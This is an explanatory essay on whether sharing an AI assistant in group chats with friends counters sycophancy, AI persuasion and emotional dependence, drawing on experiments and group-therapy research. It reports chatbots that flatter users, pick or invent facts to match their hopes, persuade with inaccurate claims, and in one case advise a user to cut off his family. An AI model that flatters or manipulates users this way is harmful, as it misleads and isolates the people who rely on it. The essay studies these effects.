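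*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), by José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders, describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers made a forecast after consulting either their peers or ChatGPT. Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that the forecasts were about stock prices, and that managers who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate than those who talked to peers. This suggests that colleagues can be better advisers than a chatbot. However, the experiment did not combine the two, so it does not show whether colleagues make people less likely to follow a chatbot's wrong advice when they use it together.

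*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay and Rothschild, 2025) and *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describe experiments that put chatbots into live groups as facilitators. A facilitator guides the discussion without recommending an answer, so these experiments test a different use of AI from giving advice.

Results for people working alone vary too much from task to task to fill the gap. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering difficult questions adopted an AI's wrong suggestion 61% of the time, which is closer to the rate for groups in the COMPAS experiment than to the rate for individuals. Results were even worse in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, where people's accuracy fell from 27% to 9% with AI advice and the share who said "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. Groups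 might easily do better, but showing that would require an experiment that gave them the same questions.

### Friends and flattery

None of these experiments used an AI that flatters its users. COMPAS made the same prediction regardless of who read it, and Natali and colleagues' chatbot gave fixed answers. Participants also had little reason to hope for a particular answer about, for example, whether a stranger in Florida would reoffend, whereas Ana badly wants to hear that the café will succeed.

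Most participants also had no friendship that objecting could damage. Members of the COMPAS groups did not know each other's names and worked together only once, so they risked less by objecting than Ben would.

But all the group members in the COMPAS experiment saw the same facts about each defendant, so none of them could correct the algorithm with something only they knew. Friends can do this when one of them knows something the assistant doesn't. For example, Ben may know that Ana's last business ran out of money after four months.

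## Whether a group corrects or strengthens beliefs an AI supports

If Ben tells the group that Ana's last business ran out of money after four months, he may correct a belief that the assistant has encouraged. But he may also share that belief and strengthen it. How much there is to correct depends on how much an AI can change the beliefs of someone who talks to it alone.

### The effect of one conversation

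Hackenburg and colleagues ran political persuasion experiments with British adults, in which they instructed the AI to persuade. One conversation raised agreement with a policy statement by an average of 9.4 points out of 100, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an increase of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among those who had disagreed.

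The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring its arguments to the person never added more than a point. In the most persuasive combinations, 29.7% of checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

A friend who objects to what an AI says can't produce information as quickly as the AI can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models and elite competitive debaters could persuade people in separate text chats. The debaters had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds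 to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, debaters who had received extra coaching were as persuasive as it was.

No debater faced the AI in the same chat, so these results don't show whose arguments Ana would find more persuasive if she read both. They suggest that Ben would struggle to keep up with an assistant that answers every message with several paragraphs. His main advantage is that he knows things about Ana that no debater could have researched.

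An AI may persuade people much less in everyday use than in a conversation devoted to one subject, because the subject rarely comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Only 60% of its users ever had a conversation that mentioned the policy, and views shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation devoted to the policy shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

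Ana brings up the café herself, perhaps every evening, so a flattering assistant only has to agree.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how repeated agreement can produce a false belief. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so she changes her confidence by exactly as much as the evidence justifies, given what she assumes about its source. Her only mistake is to assume that the chatbot chooses facts impartially.

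Suppose Ana is this user. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her café would make money, but in truth it would not. Each relevant fact, such as the rent or the number of people passing at lunchtime, has a 60% chance of looking encouraging if the café would make money and a 40% chance if it would not. These are the probabilities that Chandra and colleagues used. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

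1. Ana says whether she thinks the café will succeed. If she is 60% confident, she says yes 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts.
3. It chooses what to tell her. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. Ana updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

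An encouraging fact multiplies the odds of success by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so the first one takes Ana from 50% to 60%. She is now more likely to sound hopeful in the next round, which makes another encouraging reply more likely. Once she has heard 12 more encouraging facts than discouraging ones, she is over 99% sure:

*odds of success = 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1, or about 99.2%*

The loop can also lead to the truth. If Ana happens to voice doubts in the first few rounds, the same chatbot will support her doubts instead.

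Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who became at least 99% sure of something false. Hardly any did with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly.

The researchers then tried two remedies. They first stopped the chatbot from making things up, which reduced false beliefs but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to share. In Ana's case, at least one of the two facts would be encouraging 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), even though the café is going to fail. They also told users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, which helped a great deal, especially when the flattery was frequent enough to be obvious. But some users ended up sure of a falsehood even with both remedies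 together.

The model shows that a person can reason well, hear only true statements and still end up badly wrong. It cannot show how often this happens, because Chandra and colleagues picked the probabilities for illustration and real people do not update their beliefs as precisely as the model assumes.

### Adding a friend to the loop

Chandra and colleagues modelled only one user and one chatbot. The table below extends their model by adding a friend who mentions one true fact per round. For rounds in which Ana says the café will succeed, it gives the average number of encouraging facts she hears minus the average number of discouraging ones. The chatbot's replies are sycophantic 60% of the time, within the 50% to 70% range that Chandra and colleagues cite as a rough estimate for leading models.

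| Who is in the conversation | Chatbot that may invent facts | Chatbot that states only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | +0.52 | +0.09 |
| Ana and a friend who picks facts impartially | +0.32 | −0.11 |
| Ana and a friend who picks facts that favour the café | +0.80 | +0.37 |

An impartial friend lowers the figure by 0.2, because 60% of the true facts are discouraging and 40% are encouraging. That is enough to turn Ana towards the truth if the chatbot is selective but truthful. If the chatbot invents facts, she would need three impartial friends. A friend who checks the chatbot's claims could help more, because exposing one invented fact removes as much false encouragement as five impartial facts do on average.

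A like-minded friend makes things worse without lying. He looks at two true facts and mentions the more encouraging one, as the truthful but sycophantic chatbot does, which adds 0.28.

The friend also has to be independent of the chatbot. If Ben is repeating what he read from the assistant about lunchtime trade, Ana learns nothing new from him. But if she mistakes his agreement for a second piece of evidence, her confidence rises from 50% to 69% instead of 60%.

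Ben's opinion could also change the chatbot's replies. If he voices doubts and the chatbot is as sycophantic towards him as towards Ana, it will support her hopes in one message and his doubts in the next, and the effects will roughly cancel out. If he is as hopeful as she is, every sycophantic reply will reinforce the hopes they share.

### Delusions shared with a chatbot

Psychiatrists have described a similar loop in people who are becoming seriously ill. Someone tells a chatbot about a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as reasonable, and the person returns with a stronger version, which then shapes the chatbot's next replies. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) named this loop after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Two of them have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or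 mania at British mental health clinics.

Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is evidence that a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's paranoia, but it doesn't measure the danger, because no patients took part and the researchers told the chatbot which personality to adopt.

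Dohnány and colleagues argue that isolation adds to the risk because people who avoid others have fewer chances to check their beliefs against reality. This supports the case for company, but in the original folie à deux two people, often close ones, share a delusion, so a companion may come to share the user's delusion instead of challenging it.

The person may also stop listening to others. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice. He eventually suspected the chatbot was flattering him, but his delusion kept deepening. A group chat with his family could have helped only while he was still willing to read it.

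### When friends already agree

Among groups of friends, delusion is a less common danger than group polarisation, the tendency of people who already lean the same way to hold a more extreme view after talking together.

James Stoner described an early example in his 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He gave management students a set of dilemmas, including one about an engineer who could leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. The students stated the lowest chance of success at which they would advise him to move, first alone and then as a group. On average, the groups accepted a lower chance of success than their members had alone. Later researchers found that groups could also become more cautious if their members had leaned toward caution at the start.

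In *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969), Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in political opinions. After a discussion, French secondary-school students who thought fairly well of President de Gaulle thought better of him, and their somewhat negative opinion of Americans got worse.

One explanation is that people hear persuasive arguments they had not thought of. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each like the café for two reasons the others haven't thought of. After talking, each has six reasons and feels surer, though nobody has behaved irrationally. The other explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves, and be seen, as holding the views their group admires. When Carla discovers that her friends are excited too, she may become more enthusiastic to avoid looking timid.

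Researchers have tried to separate the effect of hearing arguments from the effect of learning others' views by exposing people to one without the other. In *Group Polarization* (1986), Daniel Isenberg reviewed studies published between 1974 and 1982 and concluded that both contribute to polarization, with persuasive arguments tending to have the larger effect.

An assistant that sides with the group could strengthen both. It can list reasons for opening the café that none of the friends had considered, and its praise makes enthusiasm seem intelligent. But if arguments matter most, an assistant could slow polarisation by raising objections the friends have missed, even if it is warm about the plan.

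### Thinking it over with an AI first

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that asked people questions before a group discussion but took no part in it. The 1,173 Americans in the final sample each read a short factual introduction to one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. For the next seven minutes, some talked to an AI about their views, some wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and some watched an unrelated video. They then joined a ten-minute text chat in groups of three.

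The AI was instructed not to praise, criticise or persuade anyone. It asked people what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Afterwards, 13.8% of those who talked to it had switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral about the policy, compared with 7.4% of those who wrote alone and 6.4% of those who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, participants in all three conditions had changed their views by about the same amount overall.

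The researchers used the same AI model to score each discussion for how well people justified their views, whether they respected opposing arguments and whether they looked for common ground. Groups whose members had talked to the AI scored higher, and about 62% of them scored above the median group from the video condition. All of this benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, and the AI made no detectable difference in groups where everyone leaned the same way.

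Li and colleagues also measured how extreme each person's view was, from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongly for or against). The mix of opinions in the group affected how extreme people's views were, but the AI had no clear effect.

| Members' views at the start | Groups | Average extremity before discussion | After discussion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, with no opposing views | 88 | 2.08 | 2.39 | +0.32 |
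| Two-sided | 303 | 1.92 | 1.96 | +0.04 (not significant) |

In the one-sided groups, extremity rose by 0.24 among people who had first talked to the AI, 0.35 among those who had written alone and 0.36 among those who had watched the video. The differences between these three increases could easily be due to chance.

The researchers did not plan the comparison between one-sided and two-sided groups, and they did not assign people to them at random. They tried to include both sides in every group, but ended up with one-sided groups on broadcasting and facial recognition because too few participants held the minority view. The difference remained after they adjusted for topic and starting opinions, and it is what the older research would predict. However, a more extreme opinion isn't necessarily worse, and none of these policy questions has a correct answer.

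This is a reason to consider who is in a group chat before considering how many people are in it. Three friends who all like the café may leave the conversation more sure of it, even if each has already thought it over with a careful, neutral AI. The experiment didn't test what would happen if the AI stayed in the chat and agreed with them.

### When a sycophantic chatbot moderates people

There is good evidence that ordinary chatbots do not usually push people further in the direction they were leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or how much money to send a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they either chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning,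 or did not chat at all.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, chatting with it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, compared with no chat. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the gap would grow. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations were supportive, and the gap did not change significantly.

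The most likely reason is that the chatbot told people things they did not know. People's decisions converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing points and stated more facts, and talking to it made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people used this information while allowing for some flattery. Participants who used AI at least weekly, and so presumably knew what to expect, converged more than the rest.

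If Ana's assistant is like this one, it may mention the rent along with the compliments, and Ben would have less to correct. But these chats lasted about three minutes, and probably few participants cared about the decisions as much as Ana cares about her café. An average can also look fine when a few people go badly wrong. Even in Chandra and colleagues' model, fewer than half of users become convinced of the falsehood unless every reply is sycophantic.

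*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* covers a longer period and more personal subjects. Its 1,364 participants either discussed their own dilemmas with an affirming, neutral or challenging AI 12 times over three weeks, or did not use one. Most of the topics involved something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People who used the affirming AI were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one. They were no less willing to accept that they might be wrong.

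That is consistent with disapproval, rather than flattery, causing part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found. If so, Ben could help Ana more by challenging her than by making the assistant neutral.

The affirming AI left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral AI did (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They also became more inclined to seek advice from the AI relative to friends and family, and this shift was not measurably smaller in people with stronger social networks. Having good friends may therefore not be enough to counter a private assistant's influence, which is a reason to include those friends in the conversation with the AI.

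### When AI makes up more of the group

A group usually has one AI assistant among several people, but companies could add more assistants. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random and asked them to describe the same abstract shape. Each member then saw their partner's description and a score for how closely the two descriptions matched.

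| AI agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | About the same as with 12.5% agents |

Groups with few AI agents settled on human descriptions of a shape, such as a sitting rabbit. Groups with 75% agents settled on the agents' descriptions, which listed triangles and squares. People in those groups adopted such descriptions even though they agreed with the result less than people in groups with few agents did. When agents made up half the group or less, people were reluctant to copy a partner they took for an AI, but this reluctance disappeared at 75%.

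The words people use for a shape are very different from their beliefs about whether a business will survive, and only six people took part in each group with 75% agents. The exact thresholds are therefore not a guide to group chats. A group of three friends and one assistant is 25% AI, but the assistant may write far more than a quarter of the words. If each member posts one message, and the lengths match those in the debating experiment, the assistant writes 64% of the text.

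### Alone and in a group

A search found no experiment that measured how much an AI persuades the same people alone and in a group. The closest is Sasaki and Inaba's, but the companion in it, Yuu, was an AI.

A direct test would have to vary both what the friends believe and whether they are present. Polarisation could make group mode look harmful if researchers recruited only friends who already agreed. Recruiting only divided groups could make it look safer than it would be for Ana, who is likely to invite friends who already love the idea.

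## What group therapy shows about dependence on a helper

Even if Ben talks Ana out of the café, she may still turn to the assistant for comfort every evening. The safety claim's third prediction is that people who use AI with other people grow less attached to it. No trial appears to have tested this. Group therapy is the closest comparison, because therapists have long treated patients together and argued about whether those patients depend on them less. To understand the comparison, readers need some idea of how people come to depend on a chatbot they use alone.

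### Trials of one-on-one use

In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of daily task. Some people had personal conversations, such as about a treasured memory, some discussed practical matters such as budgeting, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Neither the version nor the task had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

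People using voice had lower dependence scores when researchers compared participants who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But participants chose how much time to spend, so this comparison was no longer between the randomly assigned groups.

Heavier users had worse outcomes with every version of the chatbot, though their problems may have come before the heavy use. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show how participants would have fared without it. People who started with high dependence tended to score lower at the end, but this may only be because extreme scores tend to move towards the average when measured again. A company that moved its most attached users into group chats could see the same fall and wrongly attribute it to the groups.

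*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined this trial with an automated analysis of more than 3 million real conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, each sign of emotional use, such as seeking support, appeared in very few of most users' conversations. A small number of users showed some of these signs in more than half of theirs. In the trial, too, dependence rose significantly only among the heaviest users.

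Studies of the average user may therefore miss how a shared assistant affects the few people who depend on a chatbot. It could help them while making no difference to most users, or it could be popular with most users and never reach them. In the trial, lonelier participants showed more signs of emotional use, and they may have fewer friends to invite to a group.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence about cause. The researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and to either emotional topics or politics.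 Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

| Change, in points on a scale from 0 to 100 | AI that seeks a relationship, compared with one that avoids it | Emotional topics, compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the AI understands them | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Feeling comfortable confiding in it | +2.5 | +6.7 |
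| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The relationship-seeking versions also left people 6 points sadder when conversations ended. People found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Using the relationship-seeking versions for a month did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health.

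Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 11 people who discuss emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI, one more shows this pattern than if they had discussed politics with a colder one. The pattern is a warning sign in the general population, not a diagnosis of addiction.

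These results suggest two ways group mode could reduce attachment even if users' friends do nothing. The company might give the shared assistant a plainer personality, or people might stick to practical topics such as restaurants and train times because others are reading. A less intimate private assistant could provide the first benefit too. In the second case, people might just have their intimate conversations elsewhere.

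Talking with an AI about personal matters also seems to change whom people want to talk to next. Among participants in the 981-person trial who had personal conversations with ChatGPT, preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% over the month, and preference for discussing them with AI rose by 11.6% (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*). Practical conversations made almost no difference. These are stated preferences, so people may have behaved differently.

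Five minutes of texting can be enough to change whether people prefer to talk to an AI or a human. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had people text about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. People who had originally wanted an AI also became more likely to choose a human after talking to one.

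This gives some support to group mode, provided that the comfort comes from the friends in the group. When Ana writes that she has had an awful day, a reply from Ben gives her a good experience with him. But if the assistant posts three kind paragraphs before Ben sees her message, she has another good experience with the assistant instead.

Some studies have found little harm from companion chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used one for three weeks with people who played word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, and after one and two weeks the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others.

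*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period and is more worrying. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using the characters for companionship had lower wellbeing, which the study links to spending less time with other people. But because it asked about time with other people only in the second survey, it cannot establish whether the characters replaced time with friends or people with few friends kept using the characters.

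### Why therapists expected groups to weaken the bond

In group therapy, several patients meet regularly with one or two therapists. The American psychiatrist Irvin Yalom lists eleven "therapeutic factors", or ways such groups help, in his textbook *The Theory and Practice of Group Psychotherapy*, first published in 1970. Many of them depend on the other patients. Universality is the relief of discovering that others have the same problem. Altruism is the benefit of helping someone else, and cohesiveness is the sense of belonging to the group. Through interpersonal learning, patients find out from each other's reactions how they come across. Patients who get this help from fellow members have less reason to rely on the therapist alone.

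A private chatbot can provide some of the factors on Yalom's list, such as information and hope. It offers much less scope for altruism, because it has no troubles of its own for the user to help with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study of 296 first-year students which suggests that this matters. Some students texted another student every day for two weeks, some chatted with a supportive AI called Sam, and others wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

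Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a better mood after talking to it than after writing in the diary. But they were more likely to return the empathy when their partner was human. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that AI companions lack this chance to give support back. The study did not test that explanation separately, and every conversation was between two parties, so it is evidence for human company, not for adding an AI to it. A group chat would at least let Ana comfort Ben in return, though she may not try if the assistant always responds first and with better wording.

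The other reason therapists expected groups to weaken attachment comes from psychoanalysis. In transference, a person unconsciously carries feelings and expectations from early close relationships into a present one. A patient whose father was hard to please might long for the therapist's approval and take a yawn as a rejection. Individual psychoanalysis deliberately intensifies these feelings. The patient lies on a couch in a quiet room and the analyst reveals almost nothing, so the patient's feelings come to centre on the analyst alone.

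Some therapists thought that a group would dilute transference by spreading it over several people. The American Mental Health Foundation's *Theoretical Foundations of Group Psychotherapy—I, Part 1* describes how this might happen. Other members keep interrupting, so no patient can stay absorbed in the therapist for long. Another patient may resemble someone's mother more than the therapist does, and so attract the feelings that person has toward their mother. Members also find it easier to love or resent a fellow patient than the more intimidating therapist.

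The group can also correct distorted views. *Theorectical Foundations of Group Psychotherapy—I, Part 2*, from the American Mental Health Foundation, explains that when one patient is caught up in an old conflict, the others are usually less involved, so they notice the distortion and point it out. Patients also accept such remarks more readily from each other than from the therapist, who is more threatening. An AI chat allows this kind of correction only if members can read each other's messages. If Ana writes in such a chat that the assistant is the only one who understands her, Carla might point out that it is just as understanding when Carla writes about her terrible ex.

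### Spread out or just as strong

The same essay from the American Mental Health Foundation describes the feelings in a group as "less concentrated" than in individual analysis but "not less intense", and so rejects the idea that a group simply divides transference into smaller portions. According to the Group Analytic Society's *Transference in Group Analysis* (2017), S. H. Foulkes, a founder of group analysis, wrote that such feelings were less concentrated on the therapist in a group, but later concluded that therapists could recognise and work through an individual patient's transference there too. The question was still under discussion when Ethan (1978) published *The Question of the Dilution of Transference in Group Psychotherapy*.

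The two views lead to different predictions for Ana. If a group weakens her attachment, she will need the assistant less and cope better when the service is down. If it only makes her feelings less concentrated, she may think about the assistant less often but still be distraught when she can't reach it.

Both views rest on therapists' impressions of their own patients, often interpreted through a theory that many psychologists reject. Nobody in this debate seems to have measured attachment in patients randomly assigned to group or individual therapy.

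Some therapists treated patients in a group and also saw them alone. According to the American Mental Health Foundation's essay, working on transference piece by piece in the group did not stop it from developing in full, concentrated form in the individual sessions. Ana would be in much the same position if she joined a group chat and kept her private assistant. On this account, the group would have to replace some of her private conversations before it could weaken the bond she formed in them.

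### Groups that depend on their leader

Wilfred Bion, a British psychoanalyst who worked with groups in the 1940s, noticed that a whole group can become dependent. He collected his papers on groups in *Experiences in Groups* (1961). As *The ‘Work Group’* explains, Bion thought that two states of mind exist side by side in every group. In what he called work-group mentality, members face their task realistically and manage the tensions it causes. In basic-assumption mentality, strong feelings divert them from the task without their realising it.

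Dependence is one of the three forms of this diversion. Members act as though they had met so that their leader could look after them, and they expect the leader to solve every problem, whether or not that is the leader's job. Bion observed that the atmosphere can improve when a group is diverted in this way, because the members are avoiding something difficult. They are likely to attack or ignore anyone who notices and objects.

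Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla start a group chat with an AI assistant to plan a holiday. They ask it where to stay, then who should pay for a broken suitcase, then whether Ben was rude at dinner. They are all pleased that they argue so little. When Carla suggests that they sort out the suitcase themselves, nobody answers. All three now depend on the assistant, and this looks normal to each of them because they see the others doing it too.

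Bion's account is his own interpretation of groups he observed, and it is hard to test. He also thought that some dependence could help a group whose task called for it. Still, his observations show why being in a group does not always prevent dependence.

Being in a group doesn't prevent patients from forming a bond with a particular leader. In *Motivation to Consent and Adhere to the FORT Randomized Controlled Trial*, four people from a six-session group programme in Canada singled out the same leader and described the relationship they felt they had built. These four interviews cannot show whether individual sessions would have produced a stronger bond.

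Members also compete for the therapist's attention. American Mental Health Foundation's *The Foundations of Psychodynamic Group Therapy, Part 2* describes patients who help a fellow member see that he is fixated on the therapist, then assert their own claim to the therapist and resent how little attention they get. A therapist with eight patients cannot answer them all at once, which may be part of why patients turn to each other. An AI can reply to all eight within seconds. If scarce attention helps loosen the bond with a therapist, a shared assistant will not reproduce the effect unless someone deliberately makes it respond more slowly or less often.

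### Similar recovery, unknown dependence

There is much better evidence on whether patients recover equally well in groups. A 2016 meta-analysis by Gary Burlingame and colleagues compared group therapy with individual therapy. In an article for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, they explain that earlier reviews had mixed fair comparisons with unfair ones. A study that compares 20 individual sessions of one treatment with 10 group sessions of another is weak evidence about the effect of the format. Burlingame and colleagues screened more than 500 articles and separately analysed the 46 studies in which both formats had the same treatment, kind of patients and dose.

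In those studies the two formats differed by g = −0.01, or a hundredth of a standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, so on average the formats worked equally well. This is a strong result for a health service that wants to treat more people with the same number of therapists.

The group therapy studies compared how well patients recovered, so they don't show that patients in groups were less dependent on their therapists. Two people could improve equally on a depression questionnaire even if one has finished treatment and rings a friend when she feels low, while the other panics if his therapist takes a week off. Equal recovery is compatible with less dependence in groups, more dependence or no difference.

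*Patients' care dependency in mental health care* describes the development of the Care Dependency Questionnaire, which measures patients' dependence on a therapist. Separate parts cover needing the therapist's advice to make decisions, dreading the end of contact, and seeing the treatment as the only thing to hold on to. Patients rate each statement from 1 to 7.

*Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)* used an 18-question version of the questionnaire, which people in intensive day treatment for depression filled in every two weeks from week 2 to week 8. These patients also attended group therapy, but the questions always referred to their individual therapist. A search found no study comparing scores in individual and group therapy.

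Researchers could easily adapt the questionnaire for AI by replacing "therapist" with "assistant". Its questions about alternatives would be especially useful because friends could most plausibly change the answers to those. After a month in a group chat, for example, Ana might enjoy the assistant as much as ever but no longer feel that it is all she has.

### Casualties and bad influences

Groups can hurt people too. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, many Americans joined encounter groups, in which members confronted each other and expressed strong feelings in the hope of personal growth. Morton Lieberman, Irvin Yalom and Matthew Miles studied about 200 Stanford students who joined such groups for roughly 30 hours (*Encounter Groups: First Facts*, 1973). They counted 16 casualties, about 8% of those who started, meaning students who suffered lasting psychological harm that the group appeared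 to have caused.

Casualties were most common under charismatic, aggressive leaders who pushed members to open up. These leaders were also worse than fellow members at noticing who had been hurt. This favours using an assistant in a group, since Carla may notice that Ana is struggling when the assistant does not. But in the study, the other students' awareness hadn't prevented the harm.

Commercial assistants rarely attack people, but a shared one may still harm Ana by encouraging her to reveal more than she wants her friends to know, or by agreeing with them when they criticise her. In a private chat, her friends would not see what she said or how the assistant replied.

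The concern with teenagers in groups has been that they pick up bad behaviour from each other. *When Interventions Harm* (1999), by Thomas Dishion, Joan McCord and François Poulin, described two experiments in which programmes meant to keep young people out of trouble seemed to do the opposite. In one, high-risk young adolescents who attended groups together later smoked more than those who had not, and their teachers reported more delinquency. In the other, an older programme for boys in Massachusetts, those sent to summer camp more than once did worse as adults than similar boys outside the programme.

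Dishion and colleagues called the likely mechanism deviancy training. When one boy boasts about stealing and the others laugh, their attention rewards him. Even with an adult in the room, the boys can pay more attention to each other. An AI that joins in the laughter would add to the reward, which is one reason to be careful with AI characters in teenagers' group chats.

Other researchers dispute how common this is. In *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youths*, Bahr Weiss and colleagues (2005) reviewed the evidence and did a meta-analysis of treatment studies. They found little support for the idea that treating antisocial young people in groups generally makes them worse. A few programmes may have backfired while most did not. However, this finding comes from organised treatment with adults in charge, and it may not apply to a chat that no adult reads.

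### A therapy group compared with a group chat

A therapist usually chooses the members of a group. Someone in acute crisis may need individual care first, and a mixed group gives each member a better chance of hearing another point of view. Ana chooses the members of her own chat, and she will probably leave out the sister who always criticises her plans, though that sister may be the only one willing to tell Ana that she is spending too long with the assistant.

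Therapy groups also have rules, typically about confidentiality, attendance and contact outside the sessions. The leader asks members to speak as freely as they can, so a patient who tells another that he is fooling himself is doing what everyone has agreed to do. Ben has no such permission, and in most friendships the unwritten rule is closer to the opposite. Anyone in the chat can also share a screenshot of it with people outside.

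The biggest difference is the leader. *Online group psychodynamic psychotherapy* describes a programme led by psychologists with full psychotherapy training and at least two years' experience of running groups, who were supported throughout by a supervisor. Under the American Group Psychotherapy Association's *Practice Guidelines for Group Psychotherapy*, a leader is expected to keep track of each individual, the relationships between them and the group as a whole. Yang and colleagues found that language models have more difficulty even scheduling a meeting when several people speak for themselves.

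In the groups that the American Mental Health Foundation describes, the therapist avoids giving advice or answering questions and tries to get members to talk to each other. An AI assistant normally answers whoever addresses it, which draws the conversation back to itself. It would act more like the therapist if it responded to "was I wrong?" by asking what another member thought.

Finally, therapy can have a fixed end. The online programme met twice a week for ten weeks, and patients had to manage without the group between meetings. An AI assistant is available at any hour, and adding friends to the chat doesn't change that. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people become especially attached to AI companions because they are always available, validate users, seem to understand them and don't judge them.

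Using an AI in a group does change how judged a person feels, and this could work against the safety claim. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, one of the two strongest predictors of whether people chose a human or an AI was how judgemental they expected each to be. Ana is least likely to share with Ben and Carla the things she confides to an assistant because it won't judge her. She may discuss the holiday in the group but mention her loneliness only in the private chat.

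A group of friends has one advantage over a therapy group. Patients often begin as strangers and may never meet again after the last session, whereas Ben will still be around after the group stops using the chat. If the chat gets Ana used to telling him when things are bad, she could keep doing so without any assistant. Something similar happened in the study of first-year students. When it ended, those who had been texting another student were the most likely to continue, ahead of those who had been talking to Sam.

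## Who uses group chats and which risks they add

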